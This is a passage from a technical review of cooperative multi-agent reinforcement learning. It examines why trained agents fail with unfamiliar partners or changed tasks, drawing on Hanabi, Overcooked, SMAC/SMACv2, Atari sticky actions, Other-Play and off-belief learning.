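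Since the same agents did well with their own partners, Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the failure is specific to coordination and not due to the game being hard to learn. That is persuasive for two and three players, but it leaves two explanations open. The partners may attach different meanings to the same move, or the stranger's moves may lead to situations that the agent never met in training. Either could happen even if the agent uses its observations. Chirra and colleagues also found that coding agents lose far less in both games, so the losses aren't inevitable.

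### Conventions that depend on observations

Hanabi is the clearest case of agents that respond to their observations but cannot play with unfamiliar partners, because separately trained self-play agents attach different extra meanings to the same hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, by Makoto Fukushima and Tim Puphal, measures how much of that extra meaning players use.

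In Hanabi, playing the wrong card costs the team a life. For each card played, Fukushima and Puphal calculated the exact probability that it would fail, given only what the hints literally state and which cards are visible. The convention gap compares this probability with what happened:

$$\Delta = \text{average literal probability of failure} - \text{actual failure rate}$$

For example, a player may learn a card's color and play it at once. This looks reckless because the hint doesn't reveal the card's number. Among the most advanced agents in the study, such plays had an average failure probability of 41.1% if the hint is taken literally, but only 0.8% of them failed. Both agents evidently treat a color hint as meaning "play this card".

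The agents came from off-belief learning, a training method that produces them in a series of levels. Level 1 learns to take hints literally, and each later level may read more into them. Over all plays, the gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. In 425 games between people on a public website, it was 26.16. People averaged 18.52 points out of 25, compared with 24.16 for level 5, so greater skill does not explain their larger gap.

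Much of the human lead came from hints that refer to a card other than the one they touch. In 193 plays, a player responded to a color hint about one card by playing a different card that had received no hint. Based on the hints' literal meaning, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. This matches a move called the finesse, which the website's players publish and teach to newcomers. A beginner who didn't know the finesse would probably play the wrong card or none, however carefully she studied the hint.

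A large convention gap doesn't by itself mean that a team will fail with strangers, because the risk comes from relying on a code that the strangers don't share. Fukushima and Puphal note that the gap can also arise when a partner tends to hint at playable cards. More importantly, the gap measures how much players rely on unstated meanings, not whether those meanings are arbitrary. Off-belief learning aims to lead separate runs to the same meanings, and human players can learn theirs from the same guide. Either group can have a large gap and still coordinate with strangers who learned the same system.

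Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when a convention is unavailable. When a level-5 agent was about to make a certain kind of play, they removed that play from its options, so it took its next-best action. Blocking the immediate response to a color hint lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents mostly played the hinted card later instead. The share of plays that relied on an older hint rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for those plays grew from 6.4 to 17.5 points. When the researchers barred agents from ever playing a card known only by its color, the score fell by 5.77 points.

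They then divided plays into finer categories and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking these one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, but much of that came from the disruption that blocking any common play would cause. Blocking the most important category lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. Blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. When one convention was blocked, the agents could still act on the same information in another way, but blocking several at once left them fewer alternatives.

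This may help explain why teams do so much worse with unfamiliar partners. A partner from another training run is likely to differ in many conventions at once, so when one fails, the team can't easily rely on the others. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because each agent kept a partner that shared its conventions. The networks also could not relearn, and the losses would probably be smaller for a team with time to practice under the new restrictions.

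### Failure in unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues give a different explanation for many cross-play failures. An agent may never have practiced in the situations that its new partner creates, even if the two have no conflict over what anything means.

Their Button Game, a variant of the light-bulb game, isolates this problem. Bob still has to guess which pet Alice sees, but now Alice presses one of $N$ buttons, numbered from 0, and Bob sees one of $2N$ light bulbs come on. If she presses button $a$, the bulb is number

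$$2a \text{ for a cat}, \qquad 2a + 1 \text{ for a dog}$$

Even numbers therefore always mean a cat and odd numbers a dog, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't have to agree on anything. But if Bob trains with an Alice who always presses button 3, he only sees bulbs 6 and 7. When a new Alice presses button 5 and bulb 10 comes on, he has never learned what to do. In ten separate self-play runs, the pairs succeeded together but failed with each other's partners. A Bob who trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

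To see how far this accounts for the failures in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed where training episodes began. They let all ten agents in a group play with one another, saved every tenth state, and used those states as starting points for further training. They repeated this ten times. Agents still trained only with their own partners, but they now had to recover from situations that strangers had created. The upper five kitchens are from the original game, and the lower six are the new ones:

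| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
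| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 |

In the original game, varied starts more than doubled the cross-play score in two kitchens and removed the complete failures. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked mostly tests whether agents have seen enough states, and hardly tests coordination. The results in the table support a weaker conclusion, because the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank by almost 90% in Forced Coordination, but by 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. The agents in Coordination Ring had two equally good strategies to choose from, so some of the remaining gap there may come from partners choosing different ones.

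The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effects of practice from those of shared habits. All ten agents drew their starting states from the same collection, which came from their own games with one another, so they practiced in states that their later test partners had helped to create. Sharing those states could also have made their habits more similar, even though they never trained together. Testing the agents with partners from outside the group would show how much of the improvement carries over.

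Same-moment coupling evidently doesn't identify the kitchens where a change of partner causes trouble. In their audit, Tessera and colleagues found it in all five original kitchens and took it as a sign of rigid conventions. But in two of those kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, Gessler and colleagues' agents did just as well with strangers as with their own partners. The comparison is indirect, because the two groups trained their agents separately and with somewhat different methods.

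A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that agents can work with a different kind of partner either. Gessler and colleagues played Cramped Room with an earlier set of trained agents through a web page. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, although they had the skills to finish the soup. Agents from different runs may have such similar habits that they never create these states for one another. Their cross-play score then looks perfect but is little evidence of how they would do with a partner who behaves differently.

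Varied starts helped much less in the new kitchens. The exception was Demo Cook Simple, where the score rose from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar states matter there too. In the four kitchens where agents had developed private signals and had no other free source of information, cross-play scores stayed below zero. An agent can practice in every possible kitchen and still not know whether an onion on the counter means that its partner wants onion soup. To know that, it needs either a signal whose meaning the rules guarantee, such as the button, or a way to learn what its partner's signals mean during the game.

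In the Prediction Game, by contrast, the convention itself could leave agents unprepared. Once the team settles into a convention, each agent keeps seeing the same few observations and gets little practice responding to anything else. The sighted agents may have failed because they had learned to disregard their neighbors, because they had never learned what unusual actions meant, or both. Blind agents cannot encounter unfamiliar observations, but their scores still halved.

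Varied starting states would probably not help the sighted agents much. In Overcooked, a stranger's plates stay on the counter, so an agent can practice dealing with them while playing with its usual partner. In the Prediction Game, the only record of the past is each neighbor's last action, and a familiar partner could return to its routine immediately. To learn to follow a neighbor that behaves differently, the agents would have to train with one, as they did in the third stage.

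## What happens when the environment or the task changes

The environment or task can also change while the team stays the same. The agents may start in different places, their moves may have different effects, the room may have a new layout, or the reward may go to a different outcome. An agent that ignores its observations cannot respond to any of these changes. Some fixed routines still work, however, and an agent that does use its observations may not get the information it needs to adapt.

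### Which changes a fixed routine can survive

Suppose again that moves on the two-by-two grid always succeed, and that the robots start in the bottom-left and top-right corners. In a short script, the first robot goes up, the second goes left, and both then stay in the top-left square. In a repeating script, both robots alternate "up" and "left" for the whole episode. Neither script uses a sensor, but they cope very differently with change:

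| Change | Short script | Repeating script |
|---|---|---|
| None | Robots meet after 1 step | Robots meet after 2 steps |
| The robots start in the other two corners | They never meet | They meet after 2 steps |
| Each robot's first move fails | They never meet | They meet after 3 steps |
| A wall separates the two top squares | They never meet | They never meet |
| Only meetings in the bottom-right square earn points | They meet but earn nothing | They meet but earn nothing |

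The short script works only if the first robot starts in the left column and the second in the top row. The repeating script moves both robots towards the same corner from any starting position, so it also recovers from a failed move. In the original task, the team loses one step of reward by using it.

Both scripts fail because the wall traps the second robot in the top-right square. A robot that uses its sensors could notice walls on both sides, go down and take the other route. But no square on the open grid has walls on both sides, so a robot trained there would never have seen that reading or learned how to respond to it.

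When the reward changes, even good sensors may not help. The robots can sense walls but not which meetings earn points, so robots that steer by their sensors would also keep meeting in the old place. Observations help with a new goal only if they reveal it and the agents have learned to act on it.

The size of the change in reward also matters. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, later rewards count in full, and the reward at each step changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Every joint policy's return then changes by at most $\varepsilon T$. If $\pi^*$ was optimal before the change and $J'$ is the new return, then

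$$J'(\pi^*) \ge \max_\pi J'(\pi) - 2\varepsilon T$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the team falls at most 2 points short of the new optimum, whether or not it uses its observations. A team that was optimal before a slight change in payoffs therefore stays close to optimal after it. A change that is simple to describe, such as moving the goal by one square, can still change the payoffs a lot, because the old goal square loses the full reward and the new one gains it.

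### Scripts in the original StarCraft benchmark

Ellis and colleagues tested how well scripts could do in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles that many researchers used to compare training methods. Each agent controls one unit of an army, and the computer controls the enemy. Each battle always starts with the same units in the same positions. By the time of their study, the best methods already won almost every game on most maps.

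They trained two versions of each team. The open-loop agents received only the time step and their own identity, while the sighted agents received their normal observations plus the time step. They trained both versions with MAPPO and also used QMIX on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO agents had not completely solved.

On four maps, including 2s3z (two ranged stalkers and three close-combat zealots on each side) and the larger 3s5z, the open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as the sighted ones. With 8 marines against 9, or 27 against 30, the open-loop agents won often, but clearly less often than the sighted ones. MAPPO found no working open-loop policy for 2c_vs_64zg, a battle against 64 small enemies, but QMIX did. Neither algorithm found a good one for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

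The open-loop agents could also use the game's list of legal moves, which excludes attacks on enemies out of range. If an agent's script ranks "attack enemy 3" above "move right", the agent moves right until enemy 3 comes within range and then fires, much as if it had seen the enemy. Ellis and colleagues removed the list from a harder variant of their later benchmark to keep agents from using it this way. The wins in SMAC therefore show what agents can do with the time, their identity and this list, which is somewhat more information than a pure script uses.

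Scripts may have worked partly because the enemy was so predictable. In *SMAClite*, Michalski and colleagues (2023) doubted that StarCraft's built-in AI was directing the enemy units at all. On three maps, they had agents that acted at random play against the AI at different difficulty levels, with the same random seed. The enemies behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The researchers then removed the AI from the game and concluded that it had never given any orders. The enemy units follow a single order, set in the map file, that never changes during a battle. They advance on a fixed point, usually where the agents' team starts, and attack along the way.

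### Predicting value from the time step

Ellis and colleagues also measured how much the teams' estimates of future reward depended on what the agents saw. A team trained with QMIX gives each joint action a value, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow. The researchers recorded 8,192 battles played by each trained team, hid selected information and trained a new network to predict the original team's values from what remained. They tested the predictions on another 4,096 battles. When they hid everything, the new network had little information except how far the battle had progressed.

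The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average value, so 0.05 means a typical error of 5%. The last column adds the results of the open-loop agents:

| Map | Error with nothing hidden | Error with everything hidden | Did open-loop agents learn a good policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.036 | 0.051 | Yes |
| 8m_vs_9m | 0.036 | 0.061 | Yes |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 0.018 | 0.072 | With QMIX only |
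| corridor | 0.037 | 0.078 | No |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.041 | 0.087 | No |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.052 | 0.12 | No |
| 5m_vs_6m | 0.14 | 0.21 | No |

Ellis and colleagues concluded that observations hardly inform the values. The errors are small in absolute terms, but hiding everything doubled the error on corridor and quadrupled it on 2c_vs_64zg, where most of the increase came from hiding the enemies' health.

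The two tests give consistent results about which maps suit a script. With everything hidden, the error is lower on every map where open-loop agents succeeded than on any map where they failed. The gap is narrow, since the highest error among the successes is 0.072 and the lowest among the failures is 0.078.

Agents may need observations to choose their actions even when the time step alone predicts value with low error. On corridor, the time step predicted the value to within about 8%, yet the open-loop agents learned nothing useful. If a trained team nearly always wins in roughly the same way, the reward still to come depends mostly on how much of the battle is left. But the choice between two actions depends on the difference in their values, which can be much smaller than the average error of 0.55 points on that map.

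### Random armies and starting positions

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to make scripts fail. Before each battle, the game draws every unit at random from three types. The agents' units start either at random points on one side, with the enemy in mirror-image positions, or in the center, surrounded along the diagonals. An agent therefore can't tell from its identity what unit it controls or where it will start, as it could in SMAC. SMACv2 also gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range, where SMAC used the same ranges for all.

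An open-loop team trained with MAPPO on SMACv2's new battles learned no good policy on any map, including those where teams that could use their observations won often. The open-loop agents trained from scratch on SMACv2, so the result does not show how a team that learned a script in SMAC would perform against random armies.

It does allow an inference about such a team. Let $\omega$ again stand for everything that chance decides, including the armies and their positions. For a script $\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}$ from the original game,

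$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[G(\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}, \omega)\big] \le \max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[G(\mathbf{a}, \omega)\big]$$

An old script can't do better on average than the best script for the new game. If training came close to that best script, old scripts would fail too. It may not have come close, because Ellis and colleagues trained the open-loop team only with MAPPO, which in SMAC had missed a script that QMIX found. But it is hard to imagine a script that wins when the agent doesn't know which unit it controls.

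The inference doesn't establish that teams that ignore their observations are more brittle than teams that use them. Ellis and colleagues trained the sighted teams on SMACv2 from scratch as well, so teams that had learned to use their observations in SMAC might have failed just as badly after a transfer. The sighted teams' scores in SMACv2 don't measure adaptation to a changed game either, because the game draws its armies with the same probabilities in training and testing.

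Later evidence on whether the redesign worked is mixed. Tessera and colleagues suggested that it may not have increased the flow of private information between teammates as intended, but they relied on PIF, whose exact value is zero on all these maps. In the more informative prediction test, hiding everything raised the error by at least 0.12 on the 5-unit SMACv2 maps, compared with at most about 0.07 on any SMAC map, so observations evidently matter more to the values in the new version.

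### Memorized games on the Atari

Researchers had met the same problem earlier in single-player games. Most Atari 2600 games always start in the same state and respond in the same way to the same actions, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) took an agent that had done this and changed the games without retraining it, so their experiment was a real test of transfer.

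They compared two agents produced by simulated evolution. One had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the other had evolved while the game replaced 0.5% of its actions with random ones. Both then played 61 games with three kinds of disturbance:

- **A delayed start.** The agent did nothing for a random number of steps, up to 499. The memorizing agent's score changed in every game except one, where it had scored zero anyway. The other agent lost a good deal too.
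- **Random actions.** Replacing even 0.5% of actions drastically lowered the memorizing agent's scores.
- **Repeated actions.** Sometimes the game repeated the last action for an extra step. This hurt the memorizing agent just as much, but had very little effect on the other agent.

The agent that had evolved with random actions gained robustness but scored lower in the undisturbed games. Hausknecht and Stone also point out that repeated actions would not affect an agent that always chooses the same action. Such an agent follows a fixed routine that the disturbance doesn't upset, like the repeating script on the grid.

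Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, made repeated actions a standard test called sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. They compared the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen, with the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit determinism. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and observations it has encountered and follows the best one found so far.

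| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost 62% of its score in Beam Rider and at least 87% in the other games, while DQN lost at most 11%. Sarsa(λ), an older learning method, lost between 1% and 19%. Sticky actions can have a larger effect than this on agents that watch the screen. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such agents, reports that sticky actions usually reduce the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow.

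These results are only limited evidence that memorized sequences are brittle, though they are often cited for it. Machado and colleagues retrained all the agents with sticky actions, so their experiment, like the SMACv2 one, shows which methods can learn in a random game, not what happens to a finished policy. The Brute also uses its observations, which are part of the histories it stores. It fails because it treats every new history as unrelated to the old ones, even when they are similar. If a sequence changes action ten times, the chance that every change happens on time is only $0.75^{10} \approx 6\%$, so the Brute rarely gets to repeat what it has learned.

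Machado and colleagues also explain why random starts alone are a weak test. The game is still deterministic after the first moment, so an agent can identify the start from its first observation and then play the sequence it memorized for that start. They note that methods like the Brute still do well under these conditions. In a team game, each agent would also have to recognize from its own first observation which sequence its partners were about to play. SMACv2 has far too many possible starts for a lookup table. However, its open-loop agents received no observations at all, so their failure does not show how often an agent needs to observe the game.

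### New layouts and new opponents

When the layout changes, a fixed sequence of moves usually fails at the first rearranged object. A cook in Overcooked who always takes three steps right and picks up an onion gets nothing if the onions have moved, and every later step of the recipe depends on getting that onion. A fixed role is more durable. If one cook always fetches onions and the other always delivers soup, they can keep this division of labor in a new kitchen as long as each looks for the stations. The roles themselves fail only if the layout makes them impossible, for example if a wall separates the first cook from the onions.

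Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, observe that earlier studies typically tested cooperative agents only in their training environment or with their training partners. Their benchmark places agents in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar partners. An algorithm generates the training kitchens, a method called unsupervised environment design. In a related approach, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) generates kitchens by clearing one of the five original floor plans and placing the stations elsewhere along its walls, a change that would defeat the cook who counts steps.

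A low score with a new partner in a new kitchen could come from the partner, the kitchen or the combination. A test of the claim about conventions would keep the partners the same, change only the kitchen and compare teams that differ in how much they use their observations. It would also need to distinguish fixed movements from fixed roles, since a team with fixed roles can depend heavily on its observations to carry them out.

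In StarCraft, many networks can't run on a new map if it has a different number of enemies. Each enemy has its own attack action, so an agent has 11 possible actions against five enemies and needs 14 against eight. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports that, for this reason, teams trained with MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX won every game on 2s3z but could not play 3s5z. A network that could adjust its set of actions won 49.7% of games on 3s5z without further training. This network used a structured mask in its attention layers, which control how it combines information about different units. When the researchers removed the mask or replaced it with ordinary random dropout, the win rate on 3s5z fell to zero.

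These are two of the maps where Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents did as well as agents that received observations. A script can therefore be enough to win on each map, while a team that moves from one to the other may lose every game. However, the failed transfers don't show that the agents were following scripts. A policy with a fixed number of outputs can't transfer whether or not it uses its observations, and the effect of the mask shows only that the network's design matters.

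Changing the opponent avoids this obstacle. The enemy is part of the environment for the agents' team, so a new enemy strategy changes how the environment responds to the team's actions. SMAC-HARD (Deng et al., 2024) lets researchers supply their own enemy strategies. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mixed-opponent version as having the same observations, actions and rewards as the single-opponent version, so the same network can play both.

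*SLICR* (2026) goes further by training enemy teams with three different algorithms, freezing them, and splitting their strategies into a training set and a set that the agents meet only in testing. Agents are scored by the number of enemies they eliminate. This comes close to testing the claim about brittleness. A script that relies on the enemy advancing to a known point should fail against an enemy that holds its position, while agents that watch the enemy at least have a chance to go after it. A full test would also include open-loop teams, or measure how much each team uses its observations, and then check whether teams that use them less lose more against unfamiliar enemies.

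### Changed goals and the work behind the claim

Tessera and colleagues cite *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) for brittleness under "minimal variations in the task definition". Zamboni is an author of both papers. The cited paper is about how a team should explore before it knows its task, so that it can learn the task quickly later.

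The agents practice without rewards and try to visit many different states. "Many" can mean several things for a team. Let $d$ be the distribution of the team's joint states and $d_i$ the distribution of agent $i$'s own states, and let $H$ again be entropy. The paper compares three objectives:

- **Joint:** maximize $H(d)$, the variety of the team's combined states.
- **Disjoint:** let each agent maximize its own $H(d_i)$.
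- **Mixture:** maximize $H\big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i\big)$, the variety of places visited by the team as a whole.

If one agent always stays in the left room and the other always stays in the right, the joint and disjoint values are both 0, but the mixture value is 1 bit, the maximum for two rooms. The mixture objective therefore lets agents divide up the territory.

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (2025), tested these objectives on a task with two rooms and a door. The door stays open only while an agent stands on a switch, so one agent has to hold it open for the other. After practicing without rewards, the agents had to learn to reach a goal in the far corner of the closed room. Practice with the mixture objective made learning faster. With short episodes of 50 steps, practice with the disjoint objective was worse than no practice.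 Zamboni and colleagues explain that these agents had concentrated on the places each could reach without help, and that their policies had become almost deterministic.

This result comes closest to the claim, and it suggests that narrow habits can make a new task harder to learn. But an almost deterministic policy can still depend completely on what the agent observes, as when a driver always stops at red and goes at green. The agents also had no earlier task that could be slightly changed. They had practiced exploration and then trained further on their first rewarded task. The paper doesn't measure how much the agents use their observations or test a trained team on a slightly different goal.

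Another of its experiments supports the opposite conclusion. Two agents each controlled one joint of a robot arm that had to reach one of three goal positions at the edge of its range. Without any training on the goals, agents that had practiced with the mixture objective did about as well as a standard team that had trained on the task for 20,000 samples. Joint practice gave similar results on average but varied widely, and in the worst cases it was no better than starting from random networks. All of these comparisons are based on four runs.

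The agents had practiced without any goal, so they could not have learned to respond to its position. They presumably succeeded by moving the arm through much of its range, which brings it near the goal wherever the goal is. A strategy that ignores the goal can therefore still work after the goal changes, if it covers enough of the possible positions.

### Conventions that carry over to a new task

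*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where conventions help after the task changes. It distinguishes what the rules of a task require from what partners have grown used to. If only one action is good, every competent partner will take it, but the choice between two equally good actions is a convention.

In their model, a partner looks at how valuable each of its actions would be if the other player responded as well as possible. Write these values in state $s$ as $Q_s^{R}$, where $R$ is the reward function, and let the partner's convention $\rho$ turn them into an action. A new task with reward $R'$ may leave the values in some states unchanged, and there the model predicts the same choice:

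$$Q_s^{R} = Q_s^{R'} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(s, Q_s^{R}) = \rho(s, Q_s^{R'})$$

Shih and colleagues tested this prediction on 23 pairs of people in separate rooms. In each of three situations, both players chose one of four levers and scored a point if they picked the same good one. After each try, they saw each other's choice. One situation had a single good lever, and each of the others had two, so partners had to settle on one. After five tries, the researchers gave the same pairs a new task with three situations.

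The new task again had two situations with two good levers. In one, the good levers were the same as in an earlier situation, and in the other they were a new combination. On the first try, pairs coordinated much better with the familiar combination. Their convention was arbitrary, but it still worked there because they faced the same choice of levers as before.

They then built the same distinction into a neural network. One module learns the task and a separate module learns each partner's habits, and the agent multiplies their outputs to choose an action:

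$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g^t(a \mid s)\, g_i^p(a \mid z)$$

Here $g^t$ is the task module, $g_i^p$ is the module for partner $i$, $z$ is what the task module passes to the partner module, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. During training, a penalty pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. The task module therefore gives one action a high probability where every partner requires the same response, and spreads probability over several actions where partners require different ones.

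After changing the task, Shih and colleagues retrained the task module with half of the known partners, then tested the agent with the other half, with whom it had not practiced the new task. The agent did better than a similar network without the penalty, both in the lever game and in a game where two players arrange colored blocks. The test favored conventions, though, because the researchers programmed the partners to keep their habits and, in the lever game, changed only situations with a single good lever, where no convention was needed. The agent was also told which task and which partner it had.

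These conventions depend on observations, since the players must see which situation they are in before they choose a lever. But a team that ignores its observations can benefit for the same reason. In the original lever game, suppose the lever that a team always pulls drops from 1 point to 0.5. If both agents keep pulling it, they score 0.5. If both notice the change and pick at random among the eight levers still worth 1, they match one time in eight and score 0.125 on average. If only one switches, they score nothing. Keeping the old lever is better than switching at random until its value falls below 0.125. Above that value, noticing the change helps only if both agents choose the same replacement, such as the lever worth 0.9.

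## Whether a team can be robust to noise and to change at once

A policy that ignores its observations is unaffected by sensor noise, but for the same reason it can't respond when a partner or task changes. An agent can withstand noise and still respond to change if it gives each observation only as much weight as its reliability justifies. Such an agent largely disregards a single doubtful reading but responds when many readings agree.

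### Weighing readings by their reliability

Suppose two agents score 1 at every step in which they go to the same side. One agent's usual partner always goes left, but there is a 5% chance that a new partner, which always goes right, has taken its place. The agent sees its partner's moves through a sensor that is correct with probability $q$. Each reading of "right" multiplies the odds of a new partner by $q/(1-q)$, and each reading of "left" divides them by the same factor. If "right" has come up $r$ more times than "left", the odds are

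$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^r$$

The agent should go right once the odds exceed 1, which happens when the second factor exceeds 19:

| Sensor accuracy | Surplus of "right" readings needed | Average steps before the agent first responds to a new partner | Chance of ever switching by mistake with the old partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 8 | 40 | 3.9% |
| 50% | Never switches | Never responds | 0 |

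Even with a poor sensor, this agent does almost as well with its old partner as an agent that always goes left. With a new partner, it eventually adapts, while the agent that always goes left scores nothing. Noise slows this adaptation, but only a useless sensor makes the agent behave like one that ignores its observations.

However, the agent needs a good estimate of its sensor's accuracy. If it trained with a 99% accurate sensor, a surplus of one "right" reading is enough to make it switch. If the sensor is actually 60% accurate, the agent would wrongly abandon its old partner at some point with probability 2/3. Training with noise, or estimating the noise during play, is therefore part of the solution.

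### When a broken sensor looks like a new partner

In some cases the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the sensor starts to read "right" at every step, either because it has jammed or because a new partner has arrived. If the agent has no other information, it has the same history in both cases, so any policy goes left with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected score per step is $p$ if the sensor has jammed and $1-p$ if the partner is new. These add up to 1 for every policy, so whatever a training method gains in one case it loses in the other.

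An agent that also sees the score can tell in one step whether its old partner is still there, by going left and checking whether it scores. A Dec-POMDP does not automatically show agents their reward while they act, so the task's designer decides whether they see it. In the Test-Time kitchens of OvercookedV2, for example, agents learn whether each delivery was correct. A second sensor that fails independently of the first would also help.

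### What it costs to pay attention to partners

Even with perfect sensors, an agent that adapts to its partner gives something up. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use a version of the lever game with ten equally good levers and two rounds. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. If both players choose at random in the first round, their expected totals depend on what they do next:

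| Rule for the second round | With a partner that never changes its lever | With a partner that uses the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same lever | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copy the partner | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| After a miss, keep or copy with equal probability | 0.65 | 0.65 |

An agent does best with a stubborn partner by copying it, but two agents that copy each other swap levers and miss again. Randomizing helps when the partner is also adaptive, but lowers the score by 0.45 points when the partner is stubborn. An agent needs time to find out which kind of partner it has.

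An agent also cannot prepare for every partner. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent trained to be compatible with all possible policies, including senseless ones, learns the best response to a random partner. In the original lever game, a random partner pulls each lever one time in ten, so pulling a lever worth 1 earns 0.1 on average and pulling the lever worth 0.9 earns 0.09. The agent would pull one of the nine identical levers, which is the wrong choice with a sensible stranger. Each training method therefore has to assume something about the partners its agents will meet.

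### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play assumes that a stranger has trained by the same method but may have broken ties differently. Hu and colleagues train such agents as follows:

1. The designer lists the task's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, they are the 120 ways of permuting the five colors.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a separate random relabeling for each agent, so one agent's red may be the other's blue.
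3. The agents play, and the learning algorithm adjusts their policies to raise the shared score.

If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabeling, the objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

In the lever game, relabeling shuffles the nine identical levers. A team that always pulls the same one now scores only 0.11 in training, while the 0.9 lever keeps its place and earns 0.9. Robustness to strangers costs 0.1 points here. In Hanabi it cost almost nothing in 2020, when Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a self-play algorithm. They also tried an extra task in which agents predict whether each card is playable:

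| Training | Own partner | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, so symmetry was evidently only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues explain that card prediction encourages agents to act on grounded information. Twenty members of a board-game club then averaged 15.75 when playing with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot.

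Other-Play doesn't remove conventions that treat all colors alike. One trained agent used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same under any permutation of the colors. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the symmetries. Muglich and colleagues avoid this requirement by learning transformations that turn one high-scoring policy into another, and they report better coordination between separate runs than with the task's own symmetries.

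Hu and colleagues' off-belief learning goes further and removes the assumption that a partner's past actions followed any shared code. The agent reads them as if a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ had made them, but plans on the basis that everyone will play well from now on. If $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done, and $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each full history $\tau$ under the base policy, the value of its position is

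$$V(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the policy the agents are learning, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the return they can expect if everyone follows it from that point on.

If the base policy in Alice's light bulb game acts at random, it turns the bulb on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from the bulb. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so she removes the barrier, which earns 5, rather than bail out herself for 1. In separate runs of this game, all the agents learned the same grounded solution.

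In Hanabi, the researchers first train a network to infer the hidden cards from a history of random play. During training, the program draws a possible hand from this network, tries the agent's action on it, and simulates the partner's reply with the current policy. The agent learns from that imagined outcome. The finished policy can then serve as the base for the next level, which interprets hints as coming from a sensible player. The "human imitator" in the table is a network trained on games between people:

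| Agent | Own partner | Partner from another run | Human imitator |
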